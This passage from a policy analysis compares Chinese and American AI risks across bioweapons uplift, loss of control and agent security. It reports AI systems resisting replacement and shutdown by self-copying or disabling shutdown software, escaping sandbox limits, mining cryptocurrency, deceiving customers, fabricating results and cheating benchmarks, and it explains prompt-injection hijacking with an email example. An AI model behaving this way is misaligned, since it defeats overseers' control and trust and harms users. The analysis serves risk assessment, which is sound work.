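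For an American comparison, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, shortly before its release. Three of the tests overlap with those that Reflection AI ran on Chinese models (scores in per cent):

| Test | Best Chinese model | GPT-5.5 | Slightly above the typical expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 56.2 | 33 |
| Work with human pathogens | 60.7 (GLM-5.2) | 64.7 | 31 |
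| Rare expert knowledge | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 53.2 | 14 |

The comparison is rough, because two organisations ran the tests separately and may have used different editions and grading methods. Still, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out only two and three months after GPT-5.5, respectively. On knowledge of biology, Chinese models seem closer to the frontier than their overall lag of six or seven months suggests.

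All 13 open models also scored above the expert reference on the human pathogens test. If book knowledge and advice on failed experiments were all an attacker lacked, models from several countries would already have crossed the threshold, and the American lead would no longer matter. The absence of an attack suggests either that other barriers matter more or that very few people want to carry one out.

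### A small trial with Kimi K3

Reflection AI also paid for a small experiment with people, which involved no laboratory work. Ten participants used Kimi K3 and ten used Beam. None had a scientific education, and each had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. An expert scored the plans against a list of necessary elements.

Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, and so did nine of the ten with Beam. The average was 6.6 points for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points and accounted for about 85 per cent of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The data can't support so firm a conclusion. There were only 20 participants, and no group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how either model compares with an ordinary internet search. The one high score also deserves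 more attention than the zeros, since what matters for this danger is how well the best attacker does, and the typical attacker's failure is little comfort. (That person's plan might still have failed in a laboratory.)

The developer uses these results to argue that Beam adds little to the biological risk from existing open models. Any developer, Chinese or American, can make the same argument about a model slightly better than the last one, and the next developer can then use Beam as its baseline. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable.

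### What the tests leave out

Chinese models have had less testing of this kind than American ones. Remler reported in June 2026 that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons consistently left out Chinese systems, and that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentioned testing for biological risks. Reflection AI's results have since filled part of the gap, but neither its planning exercise nor the Massachusetts trial shows what a novice could do in a laboratory with a 2026 Chinese model.

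Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a set of limits in July 2025. One of its red lines, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The laboratory then tested leading models, which are now more than a year old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, however, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of them were in the "yellow zone", where developers should add protections.

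Testing also gets harder as models improve. SecureBio's staff spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 and found that it usually withheld practical details. In a separate test, however, it sometimes refused a task and then supplied part of the answer, so a refusal rate can make a model look safer than it is. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) found that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the test's dangerous questions, and GLM-5.2 refused about a third.

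### Who might use such a model

A lone individual depends most on AI, because nobody else can supply the missing skills. Participants in the Massachusetts trial were in a similar position, and most failed even with materials and equipment on hand. But there are many more individuals than terrorist groups, so even a tiny success rate matters. An individual also doesn't need to know how to remove a model's refusals, because a more skilled person can do it once and publish the altered copy.

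A group can divide the work and may include a trained biologist. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can "raise the ceiling" for expert users by letting them try far more designs. SecureBio is similarly concerned that GPT-5.5's caution probably limits novices more than experienced users, who can do a lot with general advice. The Massachusetts trial can't settle this because it included no experts. A modest gain for an expert may be more dangerous than a large one for a beginner who would still fail.

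Remler notes that most analysts study lone attackers and non-state groups, and he wants more work on small and medium-sized authoritarian states. Such a government may already have laboratories and a legitimate reason to buy materials, but too few specialists. An open-weight model could supply some of the missing expertise without a foreign company seeing its questions. Fear of retaliation, or of the disease spreading among its own people, might restrain a government more than it would a lone attacker.

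The Chinese state needs this help less because it has plenty of skilled scientists. Remler accepts that a model that outscores virologists may not matter much to it by itself, but he thinks AI could eventually make more dangerous experiments possible. For China's government, access to laboratories and willingness to use them matter more than whether its best model is six months behind the frontier.

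### The dispute over China's own activities

The United States alleges that China is violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. According to Remler, the State Department has accused China of continuing biological work with both civilian and military uses, and of never showing that it dismantled an earlier offensive programme. China cancelled meetings with the United States about the treaty in 2021 and 2022. It denies ever having had an offensive programme and says it complies with the treaty. The treaty has no inspectors to settle the dispute, and research on dangerous diseases can look much the same from outside whether it is for a vaccine or a weapon.

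Remler also points to the origin of COVID-19. The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA think a laboratory accident in Wuhan is the most likely explanation, though the CIA says its confidence is low. China calls a laboratory leak extremely unlikely. Even if the American agencies are right, an accident would be evidence about laboratory safety rather than about a weapons programme.

Neither dispute depends much on AI. If the allegations about weapons are true, China already has people who can develop them, and a better model might speed up their work. If the allegations are false, a well-intentioned researcher could still use AI to attempt a riskier experiment than the laboratory can handle safely. An American lead in AI would do little to prevent such an accident, but better laboratory safety would help whether or not researchers used AI.

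### How much a longer lead would help

Suppose the necessary defences take three years to build after the leader's model reaches a dangerous level. If a follower reaches that level six months after the leader, people are exposed for 30 months. Doubling the lag to a year cuts the exposure by a fifth, to 24 months. Keeping the lag at six months but finishing the defences a year sooner cuts the exposure from 30 months to 18, or by two-fifths.

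Even six fewer months of exposure is worthwhile if one attack could kill millions of people. But a longer American lead provides this benefit only if American safeguards hold, nobody steals the model in the meantime, and models haven't already reached the dangerous level. If the open models of 2026 are already good enough for a capable group, a longer lead won't make them unavailable.

A longer lead would be more useful for finding the threshold. The Massachusetts trial began in June 2025, and its results came out almost eight months later, in February 2026. That is longer than most estimates of the lag, so by the time governments learn what a frontier model can help a novice do, a similar model may be free to download. With a lead of 12 or 18 months, they could see the results and still have time to act. Testers could get some of the same benefit by starting before a model's release and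 reporting urgent results to governments early.

The barrier of practical skill may not last either. GovAI expects that laboratory work may become automated, with models planning experiments and learning from the results. An attacker could then get much further without manual skill or years of practice, and a model's knowledge would matter more than it does now. But the owners of automated laboratories could check their customers and orders, whichever country's model had designed the experiment.

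## Loss of control over models behind the frontier

A cyberattack or a biological attack needs someone who intends harm, but developers can lose control of an AI system even if everyone involved means well. Chinese developers have often dealt with models that misbehave, but there is no public case of a Chinese developer failing to stop one.

### Whether fixed abilities are enough

To escape permanently, a system would have to copy itself to a computer that its operators don't control, conceal what it was doing, and obtain enough money or computing power to keep running. One view is that the level of skill this takes is fixed, as it is for breaking into a hospital's badly protected computer network. On this view, any developer whose model reaches that level can lose control of it, whether or not a better model exists elsewhere.

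After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some security specialists said that weaker models could have done it too. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that "lots of models could have done the same thing", because a good harness can make up for a weaker model. Its example is Aisle, a Czech company that used a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce Mythos's results in finding software flaws. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), believes that even an open-weight model from 2025 could have escaped a similar sandbox and broken into most networks.

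Neither of them tests this claim. Kimi K3's poor results on ExploitBench suggest that some of the harder work still needed a frontier model in July. Breaking into a company also wouldn't be enough for a lasting escape, because the system would have to survive attempts to remove it.

This view doesn't depend on whether the leader's own systems are under control, because a Chinese developer could lose control of its model even if every American model behaved perfectly. It does assume that the leader's systems wouldn't be much help in catching a runaway model.

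### Stronger systems as a defence

The opposing view is that a lag behind the frontier protects people, because the ability a system needs to escape rises as the leading models improve. Better models might already have found and repaired the security flaws a runaway system needed, and might be monitoring the networks it tried to enter. A system six months behind the frontier might then fail where a frontier system would succeed.

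Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a runaway system doubles its copies each week and defenders then remove a share *r* of them. Starting from 100 copies, the number after *n* weeks is

100 × (2 × (1 − *r*))^*n*.

| Share removed each week | Copies left after ten weeks |
|---|---|
| 40% | 619 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 60% | 11 |

A moderate improvement in detection makes the difference between a system that spreads and one that dies out. A better model in the defenders' hands could provide that improvement. (No real system would keep doubling for long, because it would run out of computers.)

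But this view assumes that the leader's systems are reliable enough for people to let them monitor networks and remove intruders, and the American incidents of 2026 cast doubt on that. A defence made up of AI systems would also fail badly if those systems cooperated with the intruder. Researchers test for this possibility, and the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes collusion among its seven areas of risk, along with scheming and self-replication.

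The defenders also need access to the infected machines. An American company can't simply switch off a server in Shenzhen, and a Chinese developer that wanted to hide an accident might not ask for help.

Open weights make containment even harder, because a runaway agent based on an open-weight model could download its weights instead of having to smuggle them out of a laboratory. Even if defenders removed every running copy, someone could start the same system again the next day.

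### Fudan's copying experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai first reported in December 2024 that AI systems could copy themselves, and published a further study in March 2025. The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation, describes the later experiments. When a system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct came across information that it was going to be replaced, it copied itself to another computing environment without being told to. In other tests it devised ways to survive a shutdown. The researchers also tested American and French models.

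Qwen2.5 was well behind the frontier even then, so a follower's models have been capable of copying for some time. In that respect, the experiments support the first view.

The set-up limits what else the experiments can show. Copying a downloadable model means moving some files and starting a program, which ordinary software does all the time. The hard part of a real escape would be finding a computer whose owner doesn't notice, and a controlled experiment doesn't test that. The researchers also made sure the system saw that it would be replaced, and a model that has read many stories about machines resisting shutdown may just continue the story. If so, the result would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in everyday work, though the model could still act the same way if a similar situation arose outside the laboratory.

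A model's size also affects how easily it could spread. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in about 20 minutes. Kimi K3's weights are about 11 times as large, and a stolen office computer couldn't run them. For now, the models that could most easily spread unnoticed are small ones, which would be less able to keep themselves running.

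### Deception in tests of Chinese agents

Reuters examined more than 200 research papers and technical reports for an investigation published at the end of September 2026. It found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their boundaries. Most were controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures. Reuters found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself or evaded a shutdown.

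In a March 2026 experiment, researchers at Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents compete for simulated contracts. The researchers gave each agent its product's capabilities and the customer's requirements before it bid. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 each made at least one false claim in 88 per cent of sessions, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84 per cent. After the agents had a chance to learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for the three Chinese models. American models produced similar results.

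These agents lied to a customer to win a contract, which is bad but different from hiding something from the people who run the system.

A study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents on both Chinese and American models guessed at answers, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting that they had failed. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model invents something and presents it as fact, because these agents had information showing that the task had failed. Operators who can't trust an agent's account of its own work will find it harder to notice more serious failures.

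The clearest case of an agent acquiring resources happened while researchers were developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba. Without instructions, ROME connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it. There was no sign that it had established itself on the outside machine, so the operators kept control.

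Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that American laboratories are seeing the same warning signs, and that the Chinese examples come from less capable systems. He doesn't consider them particularly dangerous yet, but expects the misbehaviour to become more competent as the agents improve. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Chinese developers might need further advances before they encountered cases like the American ones. If both are right, the lag means that Chinese developers will face the same kind of danger later.

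According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. Results were similar for American and Chinese models, so the tendency to cheat probably comes from training methods that developers in both countries share. Models behind the frontier have the same tendency but lack some of the skill needed to cheat without being caught.

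### What Chinese developers report

Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, surveyed Chinese developers' technical papers for accounts of such behaviour. He finds that the developers are all struggling with reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers intended. In the classic example, an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, instead of finishing the race. It scored more points this way than human players did.

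Reward hacking also happens when developers train agents to write code or find software flaws. The training rewards whatever produces the right answer, so it also rewards looking the answer up. A paper from Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of prolonged training towards an imperfect objective.

Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all reported agents that used their sandboxes' network access to look for answers elsewhere. In DeepSeek's account, which is the most detailed, a model was refused access to the code-sharing site GitHub and reached it by another route. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of the company's internal systems. DeepSeek then tightened its access controls. Moonshot says Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems early in training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". MiniMax has written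 about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but not about attempts to leave a sandbox.

In late September an Alibaba group compared its own Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The study didn't measure how often the attempts succeeded. Alibaba also competes with Z.ai, whose model did worst.

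None of the papers reports an agent that broke through a properly secured sandbox or caused a security incident at another organisation, and Colville knows of no outside tester who has produced evidence of either. The lack of reported sandbox escapes is less reassuring than it sounds, because people tend to conclude after an escape that the sandbox wasn't properly secured. It is more informative that no incidents at other organisations were reported, since by that standard the American incidents were clearly worse than anything Chinese developers have disclosed.

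### Kimi K3 and the answers on GitHub

In August 2026 the American start-up Frontier Security described a test of Kimi K3 on defensive security work. The company meant to keep the model offline, but it misconfigured the test and left GitHub accessible. K3 discovered this, downloaded the test's published answers and used them instead of solving the task. According to Frontier's report, quoted by Paganini (2026) in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, most other websites remained out of reach.

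Frontier, not AISI, ran the test, using Inspect, free software that AISI publishes for anyone to configure. Early coverage overstated the British government's role. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) said K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment, and Ding and Anderson still described it that way in November. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) quotes an AISI spokesperson who called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for their own settings.

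By itself the incident was minor. K3 attacked nobody, whereas American models broke into real companies in other incidents that summer. But Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers were freely available, so K3 had no need to attack anyone. The test doesn't show what K3 would have done if the answers had been behind a password.

The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) adds that Frontier tested K3 in the form that anyone can download, whereas the American models were either unreleased or had safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that the lack of guardrails makes K3 "a very good hacking model". That conclusion goes too far, because looking up an answer takes little skill, and UK AISI and CAISI found in a separate test that K3 was well behind the American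 models at building attacks.

Whether such behaviour counts as an escape depends on what the testers allowed. UK AISI deliberately permits internet access in its cyber tests, so it denied there had been an escape when activity in one test reached GitHub. It still said that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Whether an agent left its sandbox does not show how alarming or harmful its behaviour was.

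### What the public would hear about

Since 2025 China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures have required organisations to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Colville, the measures don't require anyone to tell the public. An agent that deceived its testers but damaged nothing might not count as a serious incident.

American law is not much stricter. No comprehensive federal law requires public disclosure of such incidents, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The two countries differ more in what becomes public without a legal requirement. The public first learned of that attack from Hugging Face, the victim. In China, a victim might tell only the authorities. Reuters also notes that Chinese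 companies haven't faced the same public scrutiny or the same warnings from their own employees.

A developer that wants to publish may not remain free to do so. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found. The company said all of the flaws were already public, but it later removed the list and said future findings would appear in state databases. The list covered flaws in other people's software rather than accidents with Z.ai's agents, but its removal shows that a source of information can easily disappear.

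Chinese officials may know more than they say. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy director at China's internet regulator, said that incidents in which models had escaped test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She was referring to disclosures by major technology companies, but didn't say whether the companies were American or Chinese.

The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no Chinese developer has had an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that one has. If the public would have heard about such an incident 90 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to 9 per cent. If the public would have heard only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to 41 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure for China, but Colville's account suggests that it is closer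 to 30 per cent than to 90.

### Automated research by a follower

Apart from an agent escaping its operators, people could also lose control if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Each generation would help build the next, perhaps faster than people could check the results. This process, called recursive self-improvement, requires much more than the ability to copy files.

Some Chinese developers are aiming for recursive self-improvement. Colville reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai has named it and superintelligence as the company's goals. Clark saw early signs that Kimi K3 can do AI research. Neither shows that a Chinese company is close to recursive self-improvement.

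A shortage of computing power would hold a follower back in two ways. It could run fewer AI researchers at once, and those researchers would wait longer for their experiments to finish. If *w* is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for experiments, and AI does the rest *a* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*a*).

| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | Speed-up if AI does the rest ten times faster |
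|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 1.3 times |

A developer with few chips will usually be further down this table. Its AI researchers may make much less difference than the leader's, even if they are just as clever.

Progress then accelerates only if each generation of models shortens the work on the next by more than the growing difficulty lengthens it. Suppose one generation takes the leader 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The generations take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 40 months, however many there are. Experiments take time, so the generations can't keep getting shorter forever, but progress would become very fast before they stopped shrinking. If a chip shortage means that each generation takes the follower 1.1 times as long as the last, its generations take 12 months, 13.2 months,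 14.5 months and so on. The follower keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

A follower with less computing power might still develop dangerous AI by other means. Scarcity encourages developers to find algorithms that need less computing power, and a follower can adopt the leader's methods or use the leader's models for its own research. Suppose the follower keeps to the leader's schedule with a six-month delay. After 21 months, the leader has completed two generations and the follower one. After 38 months, the leader has completed eight and the follower four. The follower's systems would be dangerous by today's standards, but the leader's would be so much stronger that containing the follower's might be easy, provided the leader still controlled its own. If the leader had lost control of its systems, they would be a bigger problem than a runaway Chinese system.

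A pause by the leader changes this. The formula for effective computing power gives a rough idea of how long the follower would need. Suppose self-reinforcing research requires ten times the effective computing power behind today's best American models, and American companies pause now. A follower with a sixteenth of their effective computing power has to increase its own 160-fold. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes

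12 × log 160 / log 13 ≈ 24 months.

Some of that growth depends on American methods and chips. If it slowed to fivefold a year, the follower would need about 38 months. Either way, a pause by one country postpones the danger by a few years at most, unless the follower stops too or never gets enough chips. The follower would by then be in the lead, and the Americans would no longer have stronger systems to contain an accident with, though they might have learned how to control such systems and persuaded Chinese developers to use the same methods.

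### How much the lead matters

The risk that an ordinary agent escapes depends less on the length of the lead than on how carefully each developer works. Suppose, for illustration, that any developer with models above the dangerous level has a 1 per cent chance each month of losing control, and that one follower reaches that level six months after the leader. In the two years after the leader reaches it, the chance that at least one of them loses control is about 34 per cent. Doubling the lead to 12 months reduces this to 30 per cent, because the leader is still exposed for the whole period. Halving the monthly risk at both developers, with the lead still at six months, reduces it to 19 per cent.

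A longer American lead could do more than this if it made accidents with Chinese models easier to contain. Containment would require American systems that people can trust and access to the affected computers, and neither is certain. A longer lead could also give American developers time to find a way to prevent such accidents and share it before Chinese models reached the same level.

The risk from self-reinforcing research depends much more on the lead, because a shortage of chips may determine whether a follower reaches that stage at all. But the leader's advantage in chips would also get it there first.

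## Security weaknesses in Chinese models and laboratories

A model behind the frontier can still cause harm if many people rely on it and outsiders can turn it against its users. An assistant that reads its user's email and can send messages, run programs or make payments already has the access an attacker wants, so the attacker only has to get the assistant to use it.

### How an outsider hijacks an agent

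CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, as an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and this material as a single stream of text, and has to work out which parts are instructions to follow.

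*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

### DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026

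In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked into following malicious instructions than those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

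GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when no attack succeeded against it in a CAISI test. CAISI ran agents in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried to make them carry out four malicious tasks through each of these three routes. For each combination, it used a practice set to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then used it in the real test.

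Publicly known attacks are the easiest to defend against, because developers can train their models to resist them. CAISI therefore also used software that automatically searches for strong attacks on a particular model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one route. The American models also ran with their developers' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 had none. A company that runs GLM-5.2 with good filters might therefore be safer than the result suggests.

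GLM-5.2 is one model from one developer, so its results don't show that Chinese models in general have improved. The joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 covered the model's hacking ability but not its resistance to hijacking.

### Whether the weakness is Chinese

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it. Some attacks succeeded against every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeding, compared with 4.8 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 at least once in every scenario they tried it on, but Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37.

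Afterwards the researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models, including some newer ones. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 45% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Moonshot | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.5% |

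(The collection contained more attacks that had first worked on weakly protected models, which makes those models look somewhat worse.)

A developer's country and a model's general ability are both poor guides to how well the model resists hijacking. In the contest, general ability had only a weak and statistically insignificant link with resistance. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more. If so, a Chinese developer could make its agents much harder to hijack without getting any closer to the frontier.

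Attacks that beat stronger models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. An attacker who finds a way past the best-protected model can therefore often use it on other models, but practising on a downloaded Qwen model does little to prepare an attacker for Opus.

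The contest made hijacking easier than it usually is, because contestants could read the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger. A real attacker would often have to guess both.

### Insecure code and the question of backdoors

A coding model can also endanger its user without an outside attacker. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks while varying whom the code was for, a detail irrelevant to the tasks. R1 wrote insecure code 19 per cent of the time without that detail, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

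The researchers also asked R1 to build a complete website for Uyghurs. The site had no working login check, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. The flaws were much milder when the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead.

The Tibet result rests on less evidence than the size of the study suggests. CrowdStrike sent each model 30,250 prompts, but these covered 121 versions of the prompt, so each version got 250 answers. R1 therefore wrote insecure code in 68 of 250 answers for the Tibetan system, compared with about 48 for the plain prompt. If the answers were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so three or four of the 120 versions compared with the plain prompt should differ by that much by chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for why the bad results cluster around subjects that are sensitive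 in Beijing.

Another AI model graded the code, with 91 per cent accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, but words such as "Uyghur" might also have affected the grader's scores.

These results raise the question of whether someone put a backdoor in R1, meaning behaviour that is deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only after a particular trigger. Insecure code after certain words looks like a backdoor, and the Chinese state has an interest in spying on Tibetan and Uyghur groups.

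CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code, though it lacks the information to settle the matter. A saboteur would want the victim to receive working code and install it, but R1 refused to write anything for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, and in one example its code for a Tibetan bank was not valid. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate these groups with negative things, and that this affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

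CrowdStrike's study can't rule out a better-hidden backdoor in R1 or any other model. It tried 121 phrases, but a competent spy would choose a trigger that nobody would guess, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word sequences. Having the weights doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can reliably tell what a model will do by looking at billions of numbers.

This shows only that a backdoor is possible, which is a reason for caution with any developer's model. Chinese law adds to the concern because it requires companies to help the intelligence services, so a developer could hardly refuse an order to plant a backdoor. But a developer can't recall weights it has published, so other people would still have the evidence. If someone found the backdoor years later, the developer could lose customers worldwide.

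### What outsiders know about the laboratories

Users' security also depends on how the developer handles their data. In September 2026, Chinese programmers noticed that ZCode, Z.ai's coding assistant, was uploading their code to Alibaba's cloud without their consent. According to The Indian Express's *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*, the feature was on by default, and users couldn't check what it had taken because only Z.ai had the key to the encrypted files. Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes* reports that one programmer found ZCode had tried and failed 564 times to upload a 313-megabyte archive, but had succeeded in uploading a much smaller file.

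Z.ai apologised, disabled some features and published the assistant's source code. It said that a Chinese security company and an institute affiliated with the industry ministry had found that the data had been deleted. Tom's Hardware mentions similar complaints about xAI's Grok Build and Anthropic's Claude Code, so this kind of carelessness isn't unique to Chinese companies.

Outsiders know much less about how well Chinese laboratories protect their weights. Many laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. In September, DeepSeek gave a rare account of its agents misbehaving, including one that got round the company's access controls and brought down internal systems while looking for answers to a training task. A professional intruder might have found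 the same gaps.

Renting computing power abroad creates other opportunities for theft. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives planned to bring a trained model home the same way, and a thief could steal the drives without hacking into a computer.

### Stealing a model the follower kept closed

A thief gains little by stealing a model that its developer is about to publish. But Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, and DeepSeek's policy is to keep its most dangerous models closed. As Chinese developers become more careful about what they release, the models they withhold become more valuable to thieves.

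Theft from a Chinese laboratory could give criminals a capability that its developer had withheld. The same is true of American laboratories, but each additional laboratory with a dangerous model gives thieves another target.

Suppose, for illustration, that three American and five Chinese laboratories have models above the dangerous level. Each year, thieves have a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model from each American laboratory and a 10 per cent chance at each Chinese one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is 49 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if only the American laboratories had such models. If the Chinese laboratories became as secure as the American ones, the chance would fall to 34 per cent.

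### When a weakness becomes catastrophic

Most hijackings would do limited damage, such as an agent leaking a company's passwords or paying a false invoice. Mass death or the lasting failure of essential services would probably require many important systems to fail at once, which is more likely if they use the same model.

Suppose ten hospitals let AI agents manage their patients' medicines, and an attack has a 5 per cent chance of working on any one model. If the hospitals use ten different models whose weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that the attack works at all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same model, and the attack works either at every hospital or at none, the chance is 5 per cent. The average number of hospitals disrupted is 0.5 in both cases, but only the shared model creates a realistic chance of disrupting all ten at once.

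Real cases would fall in between. The contest showed that attacks that work on one model often work on others, so using different models protects less than the example suggests. But some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a shared model might not fail everywhere at once either.

Relying on one American model would create the same problem. The main difference is between closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every customer at once, but a government or an intruder could also change it for all of them. If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody abroad can secretly alter that copy, but the hospital has to install any improved version itself.

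Remler argues that running a Chinese model locally doesn't remove the acute risks, even though no data goes to China. He says that a local copy of DeepSeek's model remains easier to hijack, and that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. He is right about hijacking, but an operator can limit the damage by giving the agent less access, for instance by letting it suggest a change to a prescription but leaving the decision to a nurse.

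The actions an agent can take therefore matter more than who made it. A model that analyses an intruder's files, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face, is an obvious target for instructions hidden in those files. But if the model can only write a report, hijacking it would mislead the investigators and could not shut anything down.

Operators also need to be able to stop an agent when they notice something wrong. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, tested how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash responded to a warning of imminent shutdown. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but in only 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Nobody had hijacked the model in these tests, but a hijacker could tell it to resist shutdown.

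### Why adoption matters more than the lead

Chinese models already have many users. DeepSeek's downloads rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, according to NIST. In one week of October 2026, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens that week, though this figure doesn't measure how many users let the model control anything important.

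At a million tokens per task, 33.6 trillion tokens would cover about 34 million agent tasks. If one task in 10,000 involved reading a hidden malicious instruction, and 5 per cent of those instructions worked, attackers would hijack about 170 agents that week. This estimate depends on usage, exposure and the attack success rate, not on the distance to the American frontier. Twice as many users would mean twice as many hijackings, while cutting the success rate to 0.5 per cent would reduce the original 170 to about 17.

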